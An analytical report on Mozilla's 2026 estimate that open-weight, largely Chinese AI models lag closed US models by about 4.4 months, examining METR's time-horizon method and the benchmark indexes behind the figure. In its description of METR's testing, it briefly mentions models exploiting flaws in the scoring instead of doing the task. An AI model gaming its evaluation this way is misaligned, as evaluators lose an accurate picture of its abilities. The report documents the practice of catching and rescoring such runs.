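# Mozilla's finding that Chinese open-weight AI models trail US frontier models by about four months

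## What Mozilla reported and which models it compared

In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox web browser, estimated that the best AI models anyone can download are about 4.4 months behind the best closed models, which companies offer only as a service. Nearly all of the leading downloadable models come from China, and their main rivals come from the United States. Mozilla also reported that on 1 September 2026 the strongest downloadable model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost 60% as much to use as the closed leader and scored three points lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores that runs from 0 to 100. Kimi K3 scored two points below Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, at 30% of the price.

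Mozilla derived the 4.4-month gap from measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. The index scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and a gap in points can't be converted into months, or months into points. Together, the two price comparisons imply that the leading closed model scored one point higher than Fable 5 and cost about half as much, so the size of the discount depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison.

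### The basic terms

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and customers use it through the developer's own products or through a paid API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model.

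API providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. They list prices in dollars per million tokens, with one rate for the text a model reads and another for the text it writes. Open-weight models are also available through APIs, since any cloud company can host them, and Mozilla compared the models' published API prices.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier means the most capable models publicly available on a given date, so it excludes unreleased models.

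On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5, a closed model, to foreign nationals. According to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) puts the interruption at 19 days. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not face that risk, and Mozilla uses the episode to support its case.

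### Two editions with different yardsticks

Mozilla published the first edition on 14 July 2026 and version 1.1 on 15 September, with data up to 1 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most of the report's capability data comes from other organisations. Besides Artificial Analysis, Mozilla drew on Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own capability index, and METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task a model can handle. Mozilla took many individual benchmark results from the companies that make the models, and labels them as mostly vendor-run. The usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models.

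The main evidence Mozilla commissioned is a survey of developers by the research firm SlashData. Carey (2026) reports in *Mozilla Report* that SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026, whereas Mozilla announced a survey of "950+". The smaller number is probably a subset, because one chart in version 1.1 covers only 954 professional developers, while others cover about 1,410 respondents.

The July edition put the gap between open and closed models at 3.3%, and the September edition at three points. These two figures don't establish a trend. The July figure comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models using people's votes for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. On that measure, @IT reports, closed models led by 8.04% in January 2024 and by 0.5% in August 2024. The lead briefly disappeared in February 2025 with the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight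 model trained to reason at length before answering. By March 2026, closed reasoning models led again, by 3.3%.

The September figure is a difference in points between average test scores, not a measure based on votes. The dates also do not match well, since the Chatbot Arena figure is from March 2026, before any of the Chinese models that now lead the comparison were released. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* describes the 3.3 points as an average across leading industry benchmarks, which makes the July figure look more like the September one than it is.

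Mozilla's July announcement said the gap had "narrowed to just 3%". That is correct if one starts from January 2024, but the same series shows the gap widening from almost nothing since February 2025.

### The models

Most of the comparison involves five models. The release date below for Kimi K3 comes from Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, the date for GLM-5.2 from Epoch AI, and the date for DeepSeek V4 from the Los Angeles Times' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026).

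| Model | Developer | Country | Available from | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 16 July 2026 | Open-weight |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) | China | 16 June 2026 | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | China | April 2026 (preview) | Open-weight |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | United States | Before 12 June 2026 | Closed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | United States | By mid-July 2026 | Closed |

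Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 only as a service and, as Hindustan Times reported at the time, was due to publish the weights later in July. Mozilla's index chart has a separate category for such models, "weights promised, not shipped". The distinction can affect a lag counted in months, because a model may be announced weeks before people can download it.

The Chinese models are very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest version of DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion and GLM-5.2 has 744 billion. Mozilla concedes that few of the people allowed to download Kimi K3 could run it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that, in Moonshot's own benchmark results, Kimi K3 generally beat two slightly older American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It trailed Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol.

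This line-up was soon out of date. By 11 September, four days before Mozilla published version 1.1, two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, held the top places on one public leaderboard for work in a computer terminal. Chinese developers have also released newer models. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models as they come out, had access to GLM-5.4 by late November. He also noted the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which again came out first as a paid service, with the weights promised for later.

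### Open against closed, or China against the United States

Mozilla grouped models by whether they were open or closed, not by country, and called the 4.4-month gap the "measured open–closed lag". The press framed it as a gap between China and the US. Tom's Hardware compared China's open-weight models with "frontier US offerings" in its headline, and the French site Developpez.com compared them with closed American models in the full title of its article, *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois*.

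This reading is mostly right for the top of the table. Eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Cheap models can rank high on use without being the most capable, but evidence about capability points the same way. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026), an opinion piece that predates the release of Kimi K3's weights, lists the four strongest downloadable models on the Artificial Analysis index, all Chinese. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) names Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 among the leaders in the September edition, with the French company Mistral further down. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that "the open frontier is becoming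 increasingly Chinese-built."

Below the top models, the division between Chinese open models and American closed ones is less consistent. American companies also publish weights. Thinking Machines has released a smaller model, Inkling-Small, under a permissive licence, and Krikorian writes in his introduction to version 1.1 that a major US lab had returned to open weights since the first draft. Chinese companies sometimes sell access to a model before they release its weights. The 4.4 months therefore describe how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones. They would be a poor estimate of the gap between the two countries' AI industries, because such an estimate would have to include models that neither side has made public.

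### Why open weights are not open source

Despite its title, Mozilla's report is mainly about open-weight models, and Mozilla uses "open" to mean that a model's weights can be downloaded, unless it specifies otherwise. "Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires developers to supply the parameters, the code and information about the training data, in enough detail for others to use, study, modify and share the system.

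Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe, an account of what the developer trained the model on and how it prepared that material. This alone disqualifies all 16 under the OSI's definition of open source AI. Mozilla's chart is slightly confusing because it appears beside the OSI's ten criteria for ordinary software, a separate list that deals with licences and source code and doesn't mention training data.

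Some releases also have licensing problems. Mistral Medium 3.5 has a modified version of the permissive MIT licence with a revenue-based exception, so not every company can use it on the same terms. A Swiss public consortium showed that full openness is possible in practice by training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and training code.

The missing data recipe may matter little to someone who only wants to run a model, but it matters more to anyone trying to work out how the Chinese developers caught up. The US government has accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. A published account of the training data would help outsiders check that accusation, but none was released with the weights. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's July figures with approval but treats "open weights" and "Open Source AI"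 as separate categories.

### Mozilla's interest in the result

Mozilla campaigns on this subject. *Owners, not renters*, its AI strategy, describes moving people away from rented, closed AI as central to its work. BetaNews' *State of Mozilla report outlines an alternative vision for AI* says Mozilla has planned more than $650 million through 2026 for open-source AI infrastructure, start-ups and tools to counter market concentration, and The Logic (2026) names two AI start-ups that Mozilla's venture arm has backed. In July Mozilla joined companies such as Microsoft and Palantir in signing an open letter that warned Washington against over-restricting open models. Mozilla promotes the report on its front page under the heading "Open Source AI Is Winning". Krikorian had switched to Kimi K3 for many everyday tasks within days of its launch. According to Tom's Hardware, he told TIME magazine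 that the report was partly advocacy.

The advocacy shows in at least one prominent claim. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. Both figures are for OpenRouter alone. The first is the open-weight share of its traffic in late 2025, and the second, which Tom's Hardware traces to the Linux Foundation, covers May to September 2025. OpenRouter's data excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same shares among them.

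Mozilla also discusses the weaknesses of open models at length. Krikorian writes in the introduction that "a case that hides its weak points is an advertisement." Version 1.1 lists expert knowledge work and retrieval from very long documents as areas where closed models still lead. It notes that closed providers usually bundle the security and health-data compliance that large customers require, and that DeepSeek raised its prices in August.

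Of open models' weaknesses, Mozilla stresses deployment most. In its survey, 79% of developers use open models, but only 51% of those users have put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Between small and large firms, the production rate rises from 54% to 73% for closed models but only from 53% to 57% for open ones.

Mozilla attributes this to missing tools and support rather than capability, but its own data only partly support that. Across all respondents, "model performance is not good enough" was one of the least common complaints, at 17%, while infrastructure cost was the most common, at 27%. But when the July edition compared developers who had given up on open models with those who stayed, poor performance showed the largest gap of any complaint, at 12 percentage points, just ahead of difficulty fitting the models into existing systems. Capability probably still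 drives away some of the users with the hardest work.

Critics have also complained that Mozilla gave little attention to the dangers of open models, such as deepfakes and the search for software vulnerabilities. *Mozilla собирает «Альянс повстанцев» из ИИ, чтобы противостоять гигантам индустрии* (2026), a summary of TIME's July article by the Belarusian news site Charter97, mentions these complaints. They are fair criticism of the report as a case for openness, but they don't affect the size of the lag.

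Mozilla computed the lag itself, using what it calls a "simplified reproduction" of METR's method, so its own choices affect this figure more than any other. For comparison, Epoch AI used its own index and found that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026.

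## How the 4.4 months are calculated from task lengths

METR tests AI models on tasks that human experts have already been timed on, and works out how long a task each model can handle. Mozilla fitted one growth trend to METR's results for open models and another to those for closed models, then expressed the gap between the trends in months. METR documents its method in detail. Mozilla's calculation is short, and most of the doubt about the 4.4 months concerns the data used in it.

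### How METR measures a model's time horizon

METR introduced its measure in March 2025 because benchmark scores give little information about what a model can do in practice. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Models of that period completed almost all of the shortest tasks but tended to fail when a task required many steps in a row, even if they could do each step separately. Human working time could therefore be used to measure a task's difficulty.

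The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original set, they took humans between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR (2026) released the current set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January. Each task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a program can check.

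According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. For attempts of one hour and four hours, it is two hours. Some tasks have no reliable timings, so METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

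METR then places the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools and returns the results of each step. After adjusting the harness on a small set of practice tasks, METR runs the model six times on each task in the main set, for roughly a thousand runs in all. Reviewers rescore any runs they find in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

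The last step is to fit a curve. METR uses a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls smoothly towards zero as tasks get longer. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and b sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. That length, h, is the model's 50% time horizon.

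Task length is only a rough guide to whether a model will complete a particular task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task set. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may need far less than 12 hours to finish a task that takes a person 12. The human times are for capable people who are new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

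### From two trend lines to 4.4 months

METR found that the horizons of the best models have grown exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. On a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, this growth is a straight line, and the doubling time determines its slope.

Mozilla fitted one such line to closed models, which gave a doubling time of 5.5 months, and another to open models, which gave 3.9 months. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so Mozilla could do this without testing any models itself.

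To read off the lag, start from the open line at today's date and go back in time, at the same height, until you reach the closed line. Mozilla's answer is 4.4 months. Over those months the closed models kept improving. With a lag L and a closed doubling time T, they went through L/T doublings, so their task length is now longer than that of open models by a factor of

2^(L/T) = 2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

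Mozilla reports the same ratio, 1.74. Its example of a closed model is Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Dividing 12 by 1.74 gives a horizon of about 6.9 hours for open models.

The ratio also shows which kind of lag Mozilla calculated, because it is 1.74 only with the closed models' doubling time. With the open models' doubling time, it would be 2.19. The 4.4 months are therefore a backward-looking lag, the time since closed models were where open models are now. Mozilla's chart heading is a little misleading because it describes closed models as handling tasks of 8 to 12 hours and open models as getting there four months later, which sounds like a forecast.

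The same trend lines give a shorter forward-looking lag, which is the time open models would need to reach the present level of closed models. They need 0.8 doublings to get there, which would take about 3.1 months at 3.9 months per doubling.

The open line is steeper, so the gap between the lines is shrinking. Each month open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 doublings, on closed models, which shortens the backward-looking lag by about 0.4 months. If both trends continued, the gap of 0.8 doublings would close in 0.8/0.075, or about 10.7 months. Counting from 1 September 2026, open models would catch up in late July 2027. The 3.1 months and the 10.7 months are calculated from Mozilla's figures, but Mozilla did not report either number.

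The crossing date is not a useful forecast because it depends on a small difference between two growth rates. Neither rate is known precisely, and a modest change in either moves the date by years. Also, if closed models started from a 12-hour horizon, the lines would cross at about 46 hours, and METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Events since September have not followed the projection either. On Mozilla's trends, the lag should have shrunk to a little over three months by late November. Around that time, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of tighter limits on Chinese access to chips and stronger defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). That estimate is conditional and doesn't come from METR's tasks, so it can't refute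 Mozilla's trend lines. But it does suggest that how fast open models improve depends on conditions that can change within a few months.

### What changes with METR's own doubling time

Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models is longer than METR's estimates for recent models. For models released since 2023, METR gives a doubling time of 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, with a confidence interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months, so Mozilla's figure is just above the interval. For models released since 2024, METR's doubling time is 88.6 days, or 2.9 months. Over the whole period since 2019, it is 196.5 days, or about 6.5 months.

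The table shows what each of these would mean. It changes only the doubling time for closed models, and keeps Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and its doubling time of 3.9 months for open models.

| Closed doubling time | Ratio of task lengths | Open horizon when closed is 12 hours | Time until the lines cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (METR, since 2019) | 1.60 | 7.5 hours | 7 months |
| 5.5 months (Mozilla) | 1.74 | 6.9 hours | 11 months |
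| 4.3 months (METR, since 2023) | 2.03 | 5.9 hours | 43 months |
| 2.9 months (METR, since 2024) | 2.85 | 4.2 hours | Never |

If the closed models' doubling time is just over a month shorter, the ratio changes moderately, but the crossing date moves from next year to 2030. With METR's fastest doubling time, closed models pull further ahead.

The lag can also be calculated from the ratio. If open and closed horizons differ by a factor of 1.74, and closed models' horizons double every 4.3 months, then the lag is 3.4 months rather than 4.4, because a faster frontier covers the same difference in ability in less time. So METR's doubling time doesn't by itself show whether Mozilla's lag is too short or too long. That depends on whether the data determine the ratio or the number of months more firmly, which in turn depends on which models Mozilla fitted.

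No single doubling time is correct. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, puts it at about three months for models released in 2025 and about four for 2024 and 2025 together. The post's author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, as companies became unable to keep scaling up the training method that had driven the acceleration. If growth had already started to slow by September, Mozilla's 5.5 months could reasonably reflect newer data. It could also reflect an earlier starting date, since growth was slower before 2024.

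METR says the trend is also somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included. For the period since 2023, it got a doubling time of 165 days with its older task set and 131 days with the new one. It attributes the difference to changes in its estimates for individual models. Estimates for early versions of GPT-4 were lower on the new tasks and those for recent models were higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better.

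### Which open models METR had measured

Estimating a trend for open models requires measurements of them, and METR has made few. According to its list of updates, METR added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models in June, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August. It added Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on 19 November 2025. Between then and the list's entry of 8 May 2026, METR added no other Chinese models, only closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

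DeepSeek V4, released in preview that April, was not on it, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had yet to be released. It is unclear whether METR measured any of the three before Mozilla published its September edition. METR says it has limited capacity and that nobody should treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Open models also take extra preparation, because METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, to keep METR's tasks private, stores none of the data.

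As of April 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, the version Mozilla cites as its source, contained no Chinese models. When METR introduced this version in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. One reason it left models out was that they had been far behind the frontier when they were released.

Mozilla names Opus 4.6 beside its figures but no open model, and it is not clear which open models it used in the fit. Unless METR added newer open models over the summer, Mozilla may have either extended the trend in METR's older open-model estimates to September 2026 or filled in missing estimates with data from Epoch AI, which it lists as a second source for the same chart.

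The numbers fit the first explanation fairly well. Kimi K2 Thinking had a 50% horizon of just under an hour when it was released in early November 2025. If its horizon had doubled every 3.9 months from then, it would have reached about five and a half hours by 1 September 2026, not far below the 6.9 hours that Mozilla's ratio implies. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same day as Kimi K2 Thinking. The OpenAI model's horizon on the old tasks was 173 minutes, about three times as long as Kimi's. At Mozilla's doubling time for closed models, a threefold difference is a lag of nearly nine months. Mozilla's two trend lines, traced back to the same date, give a lag of about eight months.

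If Mozilla did this, the last direct measurement showed a lag of eight or nine months, and the fall to 4.4 months is a projection not confirmed by tests on METR's tasks. The projection may still be right, because Chinese developers released much stronger models in the meantime and other tests put those models close to the frontier.

This approach would also mix two versions of the test. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR moved to the new tasks. At Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, that equals about three and a half months of progress. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour, the increase was only 7%, or half a month. Comparing open models on the old tasks with closed models on the new ones would therefore make the open models look further behind than they are, by an amount that depends on the model. Mozilla's 5.5 months is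 167 days, almost the same as the 165 days METR found with the old tasks. That could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the fit included older data.

Mozilla presents the 4.4 months next to Epoch AI's average of four months, and Tom's Hardware described the two as being in line. If the second explanation is right and Mozilla estimated the open models' horizons from Epoch's data, the two figures share much of their evidence, so their agreement gives less support to either one than it appears to.

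The decimal in 4.4 suggests more precision than the data can support. Mozilla's evidence, taken together, is consistent with a lag of about four months, but from METR's tasks alone, a lag of seven or eight months would be hard to rule out.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, two months after Mozilla's report, so it can't have contributed to the 4.4 months. The update adds tasks that take humans far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is unclear whether the update includes Kimi K3 or any other recent Chinese model. If it does, those measurements could replace the weakest part of Mozilla's estimate.

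### How uncertain the individual measurements are

Even where METR has measured a model, the result is approximate. On the new tasks, METR estimates the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. At Mozilla's doubling time for closed models, that more than fourfold range covers almost a year of progress, compared with the 4.4-month lag Mozilla set out to measure.

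METR's intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, so they overstate the uncertainty in a comparison between models. When two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy or hard selection affects both, and some of the error cancels. Fitting a trend through many models also averages out part of the noise. But less of the error cancels if the open and closed models attempted different tasks, and averaging helps less if only a few open models were tested.

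The leading models' results depend on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier version, counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. One or two extra successes on these tasks could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The critique also points out that many of them were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, and that Moonshot or DeepSeek could raise their scores by training on similar problems. Closed developers can do the same, and OpenAI has openly aimed some of its coding models at such work.

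METR has since added long tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only five, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. These long tasks determine whether a model's horizon is, say, 8 hours or 12.

Opus 4.6, which Mozilla uses as an example at 12 hours, is one of the models most affected. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noted that its 50% horizon had jumped above the earlier trend but its 80% horizon had not. One of them cited a METR researcher who suspected noise in the 50% estimates for Opus 4.6 and other recent models. If so, the trend for closed models ends too high, and Mozilla's method would exaggerate the lag. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

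### Is there a boundary at eight and twelve hours?

Mozilla turns its estimate into a rule of thumb: "Under eight hours either model does the job; past twelve, neither does." This is the most practical but also the least accurate claim in its analysis of task lengths.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above that length. Comparing the 50% horizon with METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, shows how gradual the decline is. *tdko's Shortform* gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which is less than a fifth as long.

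Those two points set the steepness of GPT-5's curve, with b at about 0.81 in the formula above. The next table uses the same steepness for a closed model with a 12-hour horizon and an open model with a 6.9-hour horizon. The percentages are illustrative because newer models may have steeper or flatter curves.

| Time the task takes a human | Closed model succeeds | Open model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
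| 1 hour | 88% | 83% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 61% |
| 8 hours | 58% | 47% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 39% |
| 24 hours | 36% | 27% |

The closed model's success rate is about ten percentage points higher than the open model's on tasks from four to twenty-four hours long, so it doesn't suddenly become worth using at any point in that range. Mozilla says either model can handle eight-hour tasks, but the open model fails slightly more than half of them. Past twelve hours, the closed model still completes a good share of the tasks, although Mozilla says neither model can do them. *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois* summarised the finding as a slight closed advantage on long, complex tasks. That is closer to what the curves show than Mozilla's description, although the advantage begins well below eight hours.

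Mozilla's figures cover only the 50% success level. Someone who needs a result to be right four times out of five would have to choose much shorter tasks. If both models had curves as steep as GPT-5's, the 80% horizons would be about 2 hours 10 minutes for the closed model and 1 hour 15 minutes for the open one. The ratio between them would still be 1.74 because the curves would be equally steep. If open models were less consistent than closed ones, the gap would be wider at 80% than at 50%.

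The upper limit of 12 hours was also out of date when Mozilla published it. It comes from Opus 4.6, which METR added to its list in February 2026. If closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, as Mozilla calculates, 12 hours in February would have grown to about 27 by the start of September, and open models would have been at about 15. If Opus 4.6 was instead well above the closed trend, 12 hours was a poor choice to represent closed models.

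Direct evidence that the frontier had moved came on 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The timing suggests that this model had gone past the range METR could measure. When a task set has few problems that the best models can't solve, the results show that their horizon is long but not how long. Unless the analyst leaves such models out or extrapolates for them, the lag between open and closed models will look shorter than it is, because the tasks capture the followers' progress towards the limit but not the leaders' progress beyond it.

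None of these lengths translate directly into days at work. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI to argue that METR-style charts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

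This criticism matters more for the eight-hour rule than for the lag. If an experienced employee would really take half the time METR recorded for every task, all the horizons would halve, and Mozilla's range of 8 to 12 hours would become 4 to 6. Both trend lines would move down by the same distance, so the lag would stay at 4.4 months. The lag would change only if the horizons of open and closed models shrank by different proportions when the models moved from tidy software problems to ordinary work, and METR's time horizons for software tasks can't show whether that happens.

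## How benchmark scores are turned into months

Besides METR's task lengths, Mozilla cites two indexes that each combine a model's test results into a single number. It reported a five-point gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 1 September 2026, alongside the three-point gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. To convert points to months, an analyst finds when closed models had the score that the open model has now. The answer depends heavily on which tests the index contains and on how the analyst matches models whose scores are never quite equal. In one July 2026 analysis, estimates of Kimi K3's lag ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 months.

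### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

As a formula, the weighted average behind the Artificial Analysis index is:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a model's score on one test, and the weights w add up to 1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, from November 2026. That version has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each category counts for a quarter of the total, and each test counts for between 5% and 15%.

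One test can noticeably affect a model's overall score. On version 4.3, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra was 19.2 percentage points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line. That test had a weight of 10%, so it accounted for 1.9 of the six points between the two models.

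Some components use scores other than the percentage of correct answers. AA-Briefcase tests models on tasks from simulated office projects lasting several weeks and gives each model an Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to a model's index score.

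An average also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. A model with the opposite strengths could have the same total.

The main objection to this design is that people choose the weights. The Substack author scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that agent tasks and coding made up 58% of the index in July, and that the average ignores how hard each test is, so a point gained on an easy test counts as much as a point gained on a hard test with the same weight. scaling01 considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general capability. That seems fair, although everyday usefulness may be what a buyer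 wants to know about.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Nobody sets weights by hand in the ECI. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, and a model doesn't need to have taken all of them. A statistical model estimates the capability of every AI model together with two properties of every benchmark, its difficulty and its slope. The formula is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where s is the predicted score as a fraction of the maximum, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. It is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of the length of a task.

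Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and one with 155 would score 73%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, the same models would score 98% and 99%. According to the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive to differences between models near that level and hardly sensitive elsewhere. In a plain average, the one-point difference on the easier benchmark makes the models look nearly equal, but the ECI formula accounts for the benchmark being too easy for both.

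Anthropic has adopted the same method for its own models. On its version of the scale, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has a difficulty of just under 130. The formula predicts that Claude 3 Opus would get slightly less than half of the questions right, and scaling01 reports that it got 50.4%.

To fit the index, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two benchmarks can be compared through a third, even if no model was tested on both. For example, if an old model was tested on benchmarks A and B, and a new model on B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare A with C.

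The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI appears to fix the scale using two models, since its published scores give Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. It says that a single score means nothing by itself, but that a ten-point difference should mean the same anywhere on the scale. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

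By that rule of thumb, Mozilla's five-point ECI gap equals about one doubling of task length. Mozilla's trend lines for task length are 0.8 doublings apart, so the two measurements agree fairly well, given how rough the conversion is.

Some dispute that ECI points have a constant size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130, because the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. This is a good reason to be careful with gaps measured in points, and one reason to convert them to months.

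### Three ways to turn a score into a lag

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier rises in steps, and an open model's score usually falls between two steps. scaling01 describes three ways to handle this, all of which can measure the backward-looking lag.

The nearest-above rule measures the lag from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open model. That closed model was usually somewhat better, so closed developers had probably passed the open model's level a little earlier, and the rule underestimates the lag.

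The nearest-below rule measures the lag from the release of the last leading closed model that scored lower than the open model. Closed models had not yet matched the open model's score by that date, so the rule overestimates the lag.

The remaining method fits a smooth trend to each group and measures the distance between the lines, as Mozilla did with task lengths. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they favour neither side and show whether the gap is growing. But the result depends on the shape of the line, and a fitted trend is slow to reflect a real jump. If Kimi K3 was such a jump, trend lines would make it look further behind than it is.

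The nearest-above and nearest-below rules use only the order of the models, so stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change any dates. The complaint about the size of an ECI point therefore doesn't affect these rules, but it does affect trend lines, whose slopes depend on the spacing between scores.

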